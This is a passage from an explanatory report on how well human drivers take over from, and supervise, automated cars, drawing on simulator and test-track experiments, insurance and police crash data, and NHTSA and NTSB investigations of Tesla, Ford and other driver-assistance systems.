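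Age had no consistent effect in the meta-analysis. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in some experiments and as fast in others. But people who volunteer for a simulator study in their seventies may be unusually fit, so this is weak evidence about older drivers in general.

There is less evidence on fatigue. A driver can be tired from long, monotonous monitoring without being sleepy, and the review treats the two states separately because drowsiness also dulls the senses and slows movement. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) cites an experiment in which people were 2% more drowsy in an automated car than when driving themselves. In the Delft simulator, the drivers' own rating of how alert they had been before the request was the best single predictor of how fast they pressed the takeover button. However, those drivers had been in an automated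 car for less than a minute, which was too short for real fatigue to build up.

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two road studies in which drivers responded faster with practice over several rides. It also cites a study of new Level 2 users who, after long use, reported doing more things unrelated to driving and feeling less uneasy about not watching the system. A practised Level 3 driver might therefore know exactly how to take back control but be less aware of what is happening around her.

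### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Morgan and colleagues describe a 2009 simulator experiment in which forty people either drove at 40 mph or let the car drive and took over when it alerted them to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Those in the automated car began braking immediately after the alert, but they braked less effectively than those who had been driving all along. The experimenters attributed this to people in the automated car losing track of what was going on.

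The Delft simulator experiment separates two things that a driver needs when taking back control. Situation awareness means noticing what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Spare capacity is the difference between what the driver can handle and what the task demands. Liang and colleagues measured both with questionnaires and eye tracking. They tested how much each improved a statistical model otherwise based only on the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics.

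| What the model predicted | Reduction in error from adding situation awareness | Reduction in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver pressed the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time until she looked at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time until her first conscious control input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Sharpest steering | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
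| Strongest acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

Aware drivers looked up and pressed the button sooner, and drivers with more spare mental capacity steered, accelerated and braked more gently. A driver who has been glancing at the road during her memory task can press the button almost as soon as the beeps sound. But if there are cars in the next lane, she still has to judge their speed, find a gap and steer into it within a few seconds, and she may have little attention left for doing this smoothly. The time she takes to press the button is therefore not enough to measure how well she takes over.

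The improvements are modest, and neither factor helped to predict how close drivers came to a collision. Cause and effect are also unclear, because drivers rated their capacity and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. Someone who has just swerved past a crash may well call the task difficult for that reason, so rough driving could explain the ratings as easily as the reverse. The distinction between responding quickly and driving well doesn't depend on which caused which, since different measurements predicted the two.

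Drivers are still readjusting to manual driving long after they first touch the controls. In a road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. In a simulator experiment with 46 experienced drivers, which Morgan and colleagues describe, steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become steady after the takeover. This was true whether the car handed over control at regular intervals or because the driver had looked away for too long.

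| | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis | 2.72 seconds | 85 metres |
| Notice that researchers commonly give in simulators | 7 seconds | 220 metres |
| Attention to the road back to normal | at least 15 seconds | at least 470 metres |
| Slowest non-urgent takeover in the University of Southampton study | 25.7 seconds | 800 metres |
| Steering steady again, counted from the takeover | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,100 to 1,250 metres |

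A driver who wobbles slightly in her lane for half a minute after taking over will usually be fine, but another hazard in that time would be harder for her to handle. For example, a car that requests a takeover at roadworks may hand over control just before narrow lanes and merging traffic.

### Driving examiners in real traffic jams

In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues from Eindhoven, Delft and the Dutch licensing authority tested takeover requests on real roads. The participants were eight professional driving assessors, who train Dutch driving examiners. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a wall with a screen that showed the road ahead. A professional driver hidden in the front imitated a Level 3 traffic-jam system. The participants knew about this setup in general terms and learned the details afterwards.

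The researchers told the assessors that they could take their eyes off the road while the system was active. An experimenter next to them triggered requests to take back control, for instance before a tunnel, near roadworks or when the gap to the car in front grew beyond five seconds. Some requests came at random, to imitate unexpected faults. Assessors responded by pressing two buttons on the dummy wheel while saying aloud what they were thinking. The drives lasted a little over an hour on average and produced 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests. Four of the urgent requests were escalated from non-urgent ones.

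After a takeover request, the expert assessors checked the mirrors and blind spots for free space and looked for the reason behind the request. They were puzzled when they couldn't see one. One wondered whether the car had reacted to a motorcyclist, and another suspected some traffic lights. A red screen made one assessor wonder what he was doing wrong. Looking for the reason uses up part of the time allowed, which a car could save by giving the reason with the request. The study can't show how well the assessors would have driven, because they never steered the car and it includes no takeover times.

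The assessors' mirror checks also complicate the simulator results. In the Delft simulator, drivers who looked at their side mirrors more often and for longer also tended to steer and brake more abruptly. Liang and colleagues treated this as a sign of low spare capacity, whereas an examiner would mark a candidate down for not looking. Both can be right, because a driver who already knows what is beside her needs only a glance, while one who has been absorbed in a task needs longer to find out. But it would be a mistake to design a car that rushes drivers through their mirror checks to shorten takeover times.

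With few exceptions, the assessors kept watching the road although they didn't have to. One briefly checked his phone. Another said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work". The assessors also took control 43 times without a request, apparently mostly to keep up with traffic or let others merge. One said his profession made him alert, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. The study is therefore good evidence of what a careful takeover involves, but it isn't a reliable guide to how typical Level 3 customers will behave.

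The researchers used a language model to find themes in the transcripts and checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other models produced similar themes, so the themes are less likely to be an artifact of one model. However, the four experimenters applied the rules for requests somewhat differently, so the number of unrequested takeovers depends partly on which experimenter sat next to the assessor.

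### How the experiments could mislead

Participants know that a request is coming. In the Delft simulator, there were nine requests, each within a minute, and in the Southampton study they came every 30 to 45 seconds. A customer who has gone twenty minutes, or twenty commutes, without a request has much less reason to expect one. Experiments with frequent requests therefore probably overestimate *r* and the speed of takeovers. According to Morgan and colleagues, many older studies had a single request towards the end of a drive of up to 90 minutes. That is more realistic, but it yields only one measurement per person, and the participants were often high-mileage drivers who had used a simulator before.

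Short sessions leave out boredom and sleepiness, which again makes drivers seem more capable than they would be in everyday use. The choice of participants has the same effect, because they are volunteers who are sober, awake and in the driver's seat, and some customers will not be. The Delft researchers also recruited only people who could drive without glasses.

Cleaning the data introduces another bias. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the participant either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual driving. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of what influences performance, but an estimate of *r* should include those who forgot the button, because a person who turns the wheel without switching modes has not taken over.

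The absence of real danger can make drivers look worse or better than they are. When Eriksson and colleagues compared a simulator with a real road in 2017, drivers responded faster on the road, so simulators may make people look slower than they are. Participants may also concentrate harder on a memory task when they know that nothing can hit them, and in a simulator that doesn't move they can't feel the car begin to slide or lean. Both would make their driving look worse, and so make *a* too high. But some people who stay calm in front of a screen would panic on a motorway, which would make simulator results look too good.

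The standard emergency, a crash seven seconds ahead, also exaggerates *a* for most Level 3 requests, because UN rules require more notice than that. But a real car may not always give its warning on time, as the car in an experiment does. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track or road tests of two real cars that requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. A Level 3 car should never give so little notice, but if its sensors miss the problem, the driver's performance with seven seconds' notice is irrelevant.

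Very few experiments follow the same people for long. Since practice makes responses faster, a study of beginners may underestimate *r* at a given deadline. It could also overestimate *a*, because over months drivers may lose some skill, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, and trust the car enough to become absorbed in a film. Bazilinskyy and colleagues call for longer studies with commercially available Level 3 cars. Such studies would also show whether drivers begin to ignore requests that have never seemed important.

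### Estimating *r* and *a*

For an alert person in the driver's seat, *r* is probably high. In one study with ten seconds' notice, all takeover times fell between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds. By the lognormal estimate above, only about 1% of drivers who are reading would take longer than ten seconds. Participants expect the request, so a slightly lower response rate of around 95% seems plausible for customers, though no experiment establishes that figure. The rate could be far lower for people who are asleep or drunk.

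Researchers can learn much less from experiments about the size of *a*. If the true risk were 10 crashes per 10,000 takeovers, the 466 takeovers remaining in the Delft analysis would produce about half a crash on average. Researchers therefore have to make the emergency much harder than usual, or measure harsh braking and near misses instead of crashes. They can show that takeovers go worse with short notice, and they have some evidence that an overloaded driver handles the car more roughly, but they can't convert these results into a crash rate for ordinary roads.

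We can still estimate how wrong an assumed *a* could be before the decision changed. In the earlier example of a fast motorway without a hard shoulder, stopping at once led to 50 crashes per 10,000 requests and a takeover led to 10. With 95% of people responding, handing over would remain safer until *a* reached about 48, nearly five times the assumed value. In the traffic jam beside an empty hard shoulder, where stopping led to only 2 crashes, *a* would have to fall from 10 to below 1.9 before handing over became safer. None of the biases above seems likely to change either decision.

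These experiments matter when stopping and taking over are about equally risky, as they might be if the car had to stop in its own lane in slow traffic. The driver's condition could then determine which is safer. A driver who has been watching a film and gets ten seconds' notice will probably have her hands on the wheel in time, but she will be driving before her attention has fully returned to the road.

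## Experiments on drivers who act without a request

In takeover experiments, the driver gets a signal when she needs to act. A driver who is supervising a car, or who happens to look up while the car drives at Level 3, often gets no signal and must judge whether the car is making a mistake. Doing nothing while the car fails lowers *c*, the share of the car's failures that she catches, and intervening while it is driving correctly raises *w*. Separate experiments have tested for each error.

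### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) is the most direct test of *c*. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 drivers supervise a very reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car headed for an obstacle without reacting to it. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed videos of 76 of these drivers to see when each reacted.

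A safety driver in the back seat of a Volvo XC90 imitated the automation as the car followed another XC90 at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told participants beforehand to supervise the car continuously and explained what it could not handle, including objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument panel. Thirty of the 76 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

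From the top of a rise, the drivers glimpsed either a car-shaped balloon or a rubbish bag, eleven seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid the object again, until it suddenly changed lanes and revealed it about three seconds ahead. The drivers' own car neither braked nor warned them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

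After the drive, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. They conclude that being engaged means understanding the need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is not enough.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how such an expectation could delay a response. A driver constantly predicts what she will see next. When she is driving the car herself, she brakes or steers if an obstacle grows in her view faster than she predicted. If she expects the car to brake, she tolerates more of this growth before she becomes alarmed. The explanation fits the videos, in which the drivers who crashed were later at every step, but the experiment did not test it against other explanations.

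Drivers who trusted the car were also more likely to crash. Of the 46 who reported high trust in its ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. However, the researchers asked about trust only after the event, when drivers who had hit the balloon car had a reason to say they had relied on the automation. If the link is real, it supports the suspicion that *c* falls as cars improve, because drivers trust a more reliable car more.

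### Reminders, hands on the wheel and later studies

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. When the object first came into view, 28 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel were holding it. Nine of those 30 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who could let go (26%). Holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier either. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction, so the result rules out only a very large benefit.

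Holding the wheel may help more with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers intervened successfully when the car required those who ignored its visual reminders to hold the wheel. A driver may be able to feel a drift through the wheel, but she can't feel that the car has failed to brake for a rubbish bag.

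Tivesten and colleagues (2019) analysed the same drivers further and found earlier warning signs. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, although they were looking at it just before the crash.

These follow-up papers reuse the original drivers, so they are not independent replications. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* provides separate evidence from a simulator, with hazards such as a pedestrian at the roadside. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when supervising than when driving manually. This confirms the delay but doesn't give a second estimate of how many failures people miss.

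The design of such a test can easily inflate *c*. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, for example, the simulated car drifted into the oncoming lane in a bend or braked for no reason, and the researchers used oncoming traffic to keep participants alert. This is sensible in a study of how people react to a fault, but a driver on a quiet road doesn't have that traffic to keep her alert.

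### The drivers who avoided the crash

On the test track, the other 55 drivers steered round the object without any request or warning. The car would have hit it every time if no driver had intervened. Supervision therefore prevented 72% of the crashes, which is the best experimental evidence that an unrequested intervention can make a car safer. Allowing for chance, the true share under these conditions is probably between about 60% and 80%.

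For a Level 2 driver, *c* is probably lower on an ordinary road than in the experiment. The participants had just learned about the car's limitations, they had supervised it for half an hour instead of several months, and a test leader was sitting behind them. There was also no other traffic, so they could swerve without checking the next lane. But some may have assumed that the researchers would not let them crash, which would make the experiment too pessimistic. Few people would take a serious risk to avoid a rubbish bag, but that does not seem to explain the result, since similar shares of drivers hit the balloon car (8 of 30) and the bag (13 of 46).

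None of this gives a value of *c* for Level 3. A fallback user may be reading when the obstacle appears, and reminders to watch the road would defeat the purpose of the system.

### Taking over from a car that is stopping itself

In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) studied the opposite error at the Technical University of Munich. Fifty-six people sat in a moving simulator and did a task on a tablet while the car drove at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. Twice during the 25-minute drive, the car came up behind a broken-down vehicle. Two beeps and a voice announced that the car would stop, once in its own lane and once on the hard shoulder. The participants knew they didn't have to do anything.

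Nearly two-thirds of these drivers intervened at least once. Across the two groups, drivers intervened in 48 of 112 manoeuvres, on average about six seconds after the announcement began. Almost all who intervened pulled out to the left to overtake the broken-down vehicle. When the car was heading for the hard shoulder, they did so after it had begun to steer right.

Two-thirds of the reasons drivers gave for intervening were disagreements with the manoeuvre, and only 13% were distrust of the automation. In an earlier video survey by Karakaya, 49 people preferred overtaking on the left to stopping in the lane, so the preference was not just a panic reaction. German drivers learn to use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, which may make the results less typical of other countries.

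Drivers who did not intervene most often said that the tablet task was too distracting (32%) or that they had too little time to decide (28%), so their inaction did not always reflect good judgment. Distraction lowers *w* as well as *c*, because a distracted driver also interferes less when the car is right.

No driver hit the broken-down vehicle, but four collided with traffic approaching from behind in the middle lane, and five more got into dangerous situations. One of those five drivers crossed two lanes and ended up about 20 centimetres from the guardrail.

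For half of the participants, the pedals did not respond during the manoeuvre and the steering wheel resisted their input. These participants intervened slightly less often than the others but had three of the four crashes. They could still force the car into the middle lane, where they could neither accelerate nor brake to avoid the traffic. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that partly blocking the controls makes the driver safer.

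### What a display changed

Karakaya then tried to improve drivers' decisions with a head-up display, which projects information onto the driver's view of the road. Thirty-six people took part, this time in a simulator that did not move. One version of the display marked the obstacle and showed the car's planned path to the hard shoulder. The other also recommended what to do if the driver chose to take over. A green carpet on the road showed which lane was safe, and a red line marked the middle lane when it was full of traffic.

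The recommendations did not make people intervene less. About 78% of drivers took over at least once with recommendations and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommendations did change what drivers did when the middle lane was occupied. Without recommendations, 7 of the 10 drivers who intervened overtook on the left and one stopped on the hard shoulder. With recommendations, 3 of 14 overtook on the left and 7 stopped on the hard shoulder. One driver crashed in each condition.

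| What the driver had | Manoeuvres | Interventions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working controls, announcement only | 56 | 27 | 1 |
| Blocked pedals and a resisting wheel, announcement only | 56 | 21 | 3 |
| Working controls, display of the planned path | 70 | 32 | 1 |
| Working controls, planned path and recommendations | 72 | 39 | 1 |

In the display study, drivers had 6.5 seconds before the car began its manoeuvre, compared with about three seconds in the first study. Only one of the 71 interventions came after the car had started to move over, when the display also showed a red message telling drivers not to intervene. A pause like this doesn't stop people from taking over, but fewer of them do so while the car is steering.

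How many of these interventions were wrong is also debatable. In the simulator, the car's own manoeuvre could not fail, so any crash after an intervention counts against the driver. But a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash behind it. In another of Karakaya's experiments, 35 people drove near automated cars that reacted to an obstacle in different ways. They coped best when the car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver's intervention, and worst when it stopped in its lane. By that measure, overtaking could be reasonable on a road without a hard shoulder if the next lane is free.

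Drivers are still in danger after the car stops. Most drivers who had let the car stop then pulled out into the middle lane from a standstill, although they could have passed the obstacle slowly on the hard shoulder. A full comparison of stopping with taking over would have to include crashes that occur while the driver is rejoining the traffic.

### Holding the wheel during emergency steering

A driver has much less time to interfere when the car steers sharply to avoid a collision, but even a firm grip on the wheel can resist the manoeuvre. In HERE 360's *Could humans be the most dangerous factor in an autonomous car?*, Nick Reed of the British research centre TRL says that drivers in some studies tended to grab the controls, which made the manoeuvre less effective. He gives no figures for how often this happens or how many crashes it causes.

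The closest measured case is Karakaya's test of a steering wheel that resisted the driver, although the car was changing lanes for a planned stop and participants had several seconds to react. Karakaya concludes that blocking a driver works only if the pedals and the wheel are all disconnected, which requires steering without a mechanical link. This does not settle whether the rules allow a car to resist its driver.

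The same grip can also prevent a crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite evidence that a driver with her hands on the wheel may steer back by reflex when the car suddenly steers the wrong way. But a reflex is too quick for her to work out whether the car is avoiding something she has not seen. Holding the wheel may therefore raise both *c* and *w* when the car steers suddenly.

Braking very late leaves the driver almost no time to interfere. Karakaya describes a study of urban driving by Feierle, Holderied and Bengler (2020) in which drivers had only 0.7 seconds to take over before the car braked as hard as it could, 0.9 seconds from a collision. None of them intervened. Braking this late might suit a real emergency, but a minimal risk manoeuvre is meant to be gentler, which takes longer and gives the driver time to disagree and intervene.

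### Putting the results into the inequality

The experiments give rough values for *c* and *k*. On the test track, *c* was about 0.72 for supervising drivers. The Munich drivers with working controls had 3 crashes in 98 interventions, so *k*, the share of wrong interventions that end in a crash, was about 3%. That is close to the 2% assumed earlier, but the true rate in this simulator could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 9%. The rate is probably lower on real roads, because Karakaya deliberately put traffic in or near the lane that drivers wanted to use.

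The same drivers intervened in about half of all manoeuvres, but *w* can't be that high in general. An announcement that the car is about to stop behind a breakdown practically invites a driver to object, while a car that quietly does the right thing gives her no such prompt. The value of *w* for ordinary driving makes an enormous difference. With *c* at 0.72 and *k* at 3%, the car's failure rate at which a person stops being useful would be:

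| Share of correct situations in which she intervenes | Break-even failure rate of the car |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 24,000 |

None of these experiments shows which row is right. The Dutch driving assessors took control without a request about five times an hour, but nobody judged whether the car would have been better left alone. To measure *w*, researchers would have to record many situations that the car handles correctly and count how often drivers interfere.

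The Munich results also matter for the choice between handing over and stopping at once, because the earlier comparison assumed that nobody interferes with the stop. Suppose that half the drivers in the traffic jam beside an empty hard shoulder took over during the stop, with the same crash risk as after a request (10 in 10,000). The risk of stopping would then rise from 2 to 6 in 10,000. Handing over would still be riskier, at 9.75, but by a factor of less than two instead of almost five. Drivers who steer against the system would reduce the difference further.

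The link between the two errors is the hardest gap to fill, because trust probably affects both. On the test track, all the drivers with low trust avoided the obstacle. In Karakaya's display study, trust in the automation made up nearly half of the reasons for leaving the car alone. Warning drivers more strongly about the car's limits might therefore make them both catch more failures and interfere more often. If such a warning raised *c* from 0.72 to 1 but doubled *w* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the break-even point would move from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 1,700. The driver would then stop being useful at a lower level of car reliability, despite catching every failure.

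## Road evidence from cars that need constant supervision

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American insurers fund, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered Level 2 automation. Their use on public roads is the largest real test of whether an attentive person makes automation safer, but it has no control group because nobody lets the same cars drive the same roads unsupervised. Crash records therefore can't show how many crashes the drivers prevent.

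The records also overrepresent failed supervision. When a driver catches the car's error in time, usually nobody else hears about it, but a missed error may lead to a crash, a police report and a federal investigation. Investigators therefore learn a lot about how supervision fails but very little about how often it fails.

### The MIT study of Autopilot drivers

The most encouraging road study comes from Lex Fridman's group at MIT, which filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the researchers examined 18,928 disengagements, when control passed from Autopilot to the driver, and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that the driver had in every case. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of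 their miles, so they were not avoiding it.

Drivers acted before the problem developed in about nine out of ten tricky situations, according to a summary by Rei, a Slashdot reader, in *MIT Study*. A good supervisor should do this, but it does not show what Autopilot would have done. A driver who takes over before roadworks may have prevented a crash, or the car might have handled them safely on its own. The study therefore gives no value for *c*, the share of the car's failures that a driver catches.

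Studying disengagements also makes drivers look more attentive than they are. A driver who misses a danger entirely does not take over, so her lapse enters the sample only if she reacts late or crashes, and the data contained no crashes.

Edward Niedermeyer's main objection, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, was to the study's choice of drivers. Some borrowed MIT's cars after the university had checked their criminal and driving records and trained them more thoroughly than a typical buyer. Others drove their own Teslas and had volunteered through flyers, word of mouth and online forums, including forums for Tesla enthusiasts. Niedermeyer suspected such people would drive especially carefully in a study of technology they admired. He acknowledged he was not neutral, since Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after earlier criticism, but his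 description of the recruitment doesn't depend on his neutrality. Fridman called the sample "just a small subset" when he discussed it with Musk on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

The MIT researchers cautioned that Autopilot's flaws may have kept the drivers alert, because the drivers learned where it worked poorly. If so, they would have supervised a better Autopilot less vigilantly, as Bainbridge's ironies predict. Similarly, The Drive quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, who have become complacent.

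A later study based on the MIT recordings examined 290 occasions when drivers chose to take over, according to Input. Electrek reports that the study found a noticeable drop in attention while Autopilot was on. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a driver can look away more on an easy stretch and still be ready when the road gets difficult.

The MIT data may be more informative about *k*, the share of wrong interventions that end in a crash. If none of the 8,729 takeovers in tricky situations led to a crash, the true rate for these drivers was probably below about 1 in 2,900. The rate in Karakaya's simulator was about 3%. The comparison is rough, since most of the MIT takeovers were presumably sensible and *k* counts only the wrong ones. If *k* were 1 in 2,900, with *c* at 0.72 and one wrong intervention in a hundred situations, the failure rate at which a supervisor stops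 being useful would move from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 210,000. Careful drivers would then still make a far better car safer.

### Insurance claims and police reports

Crash statistics cover everyone who bought the car, not just people who volunteered for a study. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Its researchers compared cars of the same model with and without Level 2 automation.

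Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than those without. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, showed no further reduction. BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017 had 13% fewer such claims with warning and emergency braking, and 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Adding the Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction. HLDI had earlier concluded from the first Nissan data that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but had asked for more research.

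Claims data mix motorway crashes with bumps in car parks, which could hide a real benefit. For *Convenience or safety system* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore went through police-reported crashes in 17 states and looked only at types that Level 2 automation might prevent. The results for the Rogue at first seemed to favour automation:

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes compared with unequipped cars |
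|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use it because its lane centring works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. Cicchino found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The headlights, or the kind of person who buys the better-equipped car, could explain the extra reduction. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

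Neither institute knew whether the automation was on when a crash happened, so both could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. If drivers used the system for a tenth of their motorway miles and it halved the crashes on those miles, total motorway crashes would fall by only 5%. The cars studied are also old by now. The studies are good evidence against the claim that Level 2 automation has already made these cars much safer, and they give no sign that it made them much more dangerous.

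The results for emergency braking also show that a person and a machine can work well together when the machine is the backup. The driver stays in charge, and the system is inactive almost all the time but brakes when she has missed something. It combines a high *c* with a low *w* (the share of correct situations in which the backup interferes), which human supervisors find very hard to do.

### What federal investigators found in Tesla crashes

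The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has looked at individual crashes in much more detail. For NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published in April of that year, investigators reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They sorted them as follows:

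| What the investigators concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 |
| The driver was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, the cause was unclear, or other | 414 |

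Fourteen people died in the 211 frontal crashes. For 109 of these crashes, the investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. This time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, at least ten seconds in 19 of those, and less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

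In July 2023, for example, a Model Y drove into the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. In the takeover experiments, people took an average of 2.72 seconds to act after a signal. Most of the drivers who crashed had at least that long to act but received no signal, so they probably crashed because they didn't notice the danger, and only rarely because they reacted too slowly.

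These figures do not show that drivers miss most failures, because nobody counted the lorries that drivers did brake for. The crashes are also hard to count. Tesla's automatic crash reports come mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

The 111 accidental overrides are the clearest road evidence that a driver's input can cause a crash. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering, while the cruise control kept the car at speed. Many drivers probably didn't realise they were now steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

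Override crashes were about half as common as frontal crashes but did much less harm. The 55 studied in detail caused one recorded injury and no deaths, while 143 frontal crashes caused 49 injuries and ten deaths. Carmakers can prevent many override crashes. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it.

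NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with automation that people could use almost anywhere. Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and added controls and warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. By May 2024, NHTSA had received more than 20 reports of crashes with Autopilot engaged in updated cars, according to The Washington Times (2024). That figure can't show whether the crash rate fell without the miles driven.

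### Newer systems and hands-free driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has raised the question of whether the car and its driver have trouble seeing in the same conditions. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust, having identified nine, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras had very poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

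Low sun dazzles people as well as cameras, so a supervisor is least likely to help when glare impairs this system. NHTSA's inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

A separate inquiry concerns cars that run red lights or drive on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott) reports that the inquiry covered 62 complaints by December 2025, and that many drivers in accidents said they had no warning before the car behaved erratically. A driver can recognise these errors more easily than a car hidden by glare, but may have only a moment to correct them. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026)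 reported three more deadly crashes from federal filings, though redactions limit what outsiders can learn from such records.

Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. On two nights in early 2024, Fords running BlueCruise drove into stationary cars on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, attributed both crashes partly to the drivers' overreliance on the system. It also found the driver monitoring ineffective, because drivers could glance away unnoticed and the system could not distinguish someone watching the road from someone looking at a phone held in front of it (NTSB, 2026).

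The cars had been travelling at over 70 mph. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph or above, because the sensors often make false detections at long range. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes this limit and opens a deeper investigation of 129,222 cars. People usually recognise a stopped car in the lane at once, so *c* ought to be high here, although darkness would lower it.

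Many drivers do seem to catch this failure. The agency found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash across Ford's Level 2 systems. In one group of reports, drivers often described braking hard because the car had unexpectedly failed to slow for a vehicle ahead. In other cases, the emergency braking activated. Owners rarely report near misses, so the true number of catches is presumably higher, but these reports can't be used to calculate how often drivers catch the failure.

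Ford maintains that BlueCruise is safer than driving unassisted "if drivers pay attention", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. That may well be true, but whether drivers do pay attention is in dispute.

### Can a camera keep a driver's mind on the road?

Crash investigations make driver monitoring look less effective than it is, because they cover only the cases in which it failed. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's checks, and Ford's camera did not prevent the two fatal collisions. The investigations leave out cases in which a reminder made a driver put down her phone and she then braked normally.

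On the test track described earlier, reminders kept nearly all the drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% of the drivers still hit the obstacle. This result supports the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, in its main objection to rules that allow hands-free Level 2 driving on motorways as long as the car checks that the driver is looking ahead. A camera can't detect whether a driver's mind is elsewhere, and ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) argues that a driver who isn't fully focused lacks the awareness to prevent a crash.

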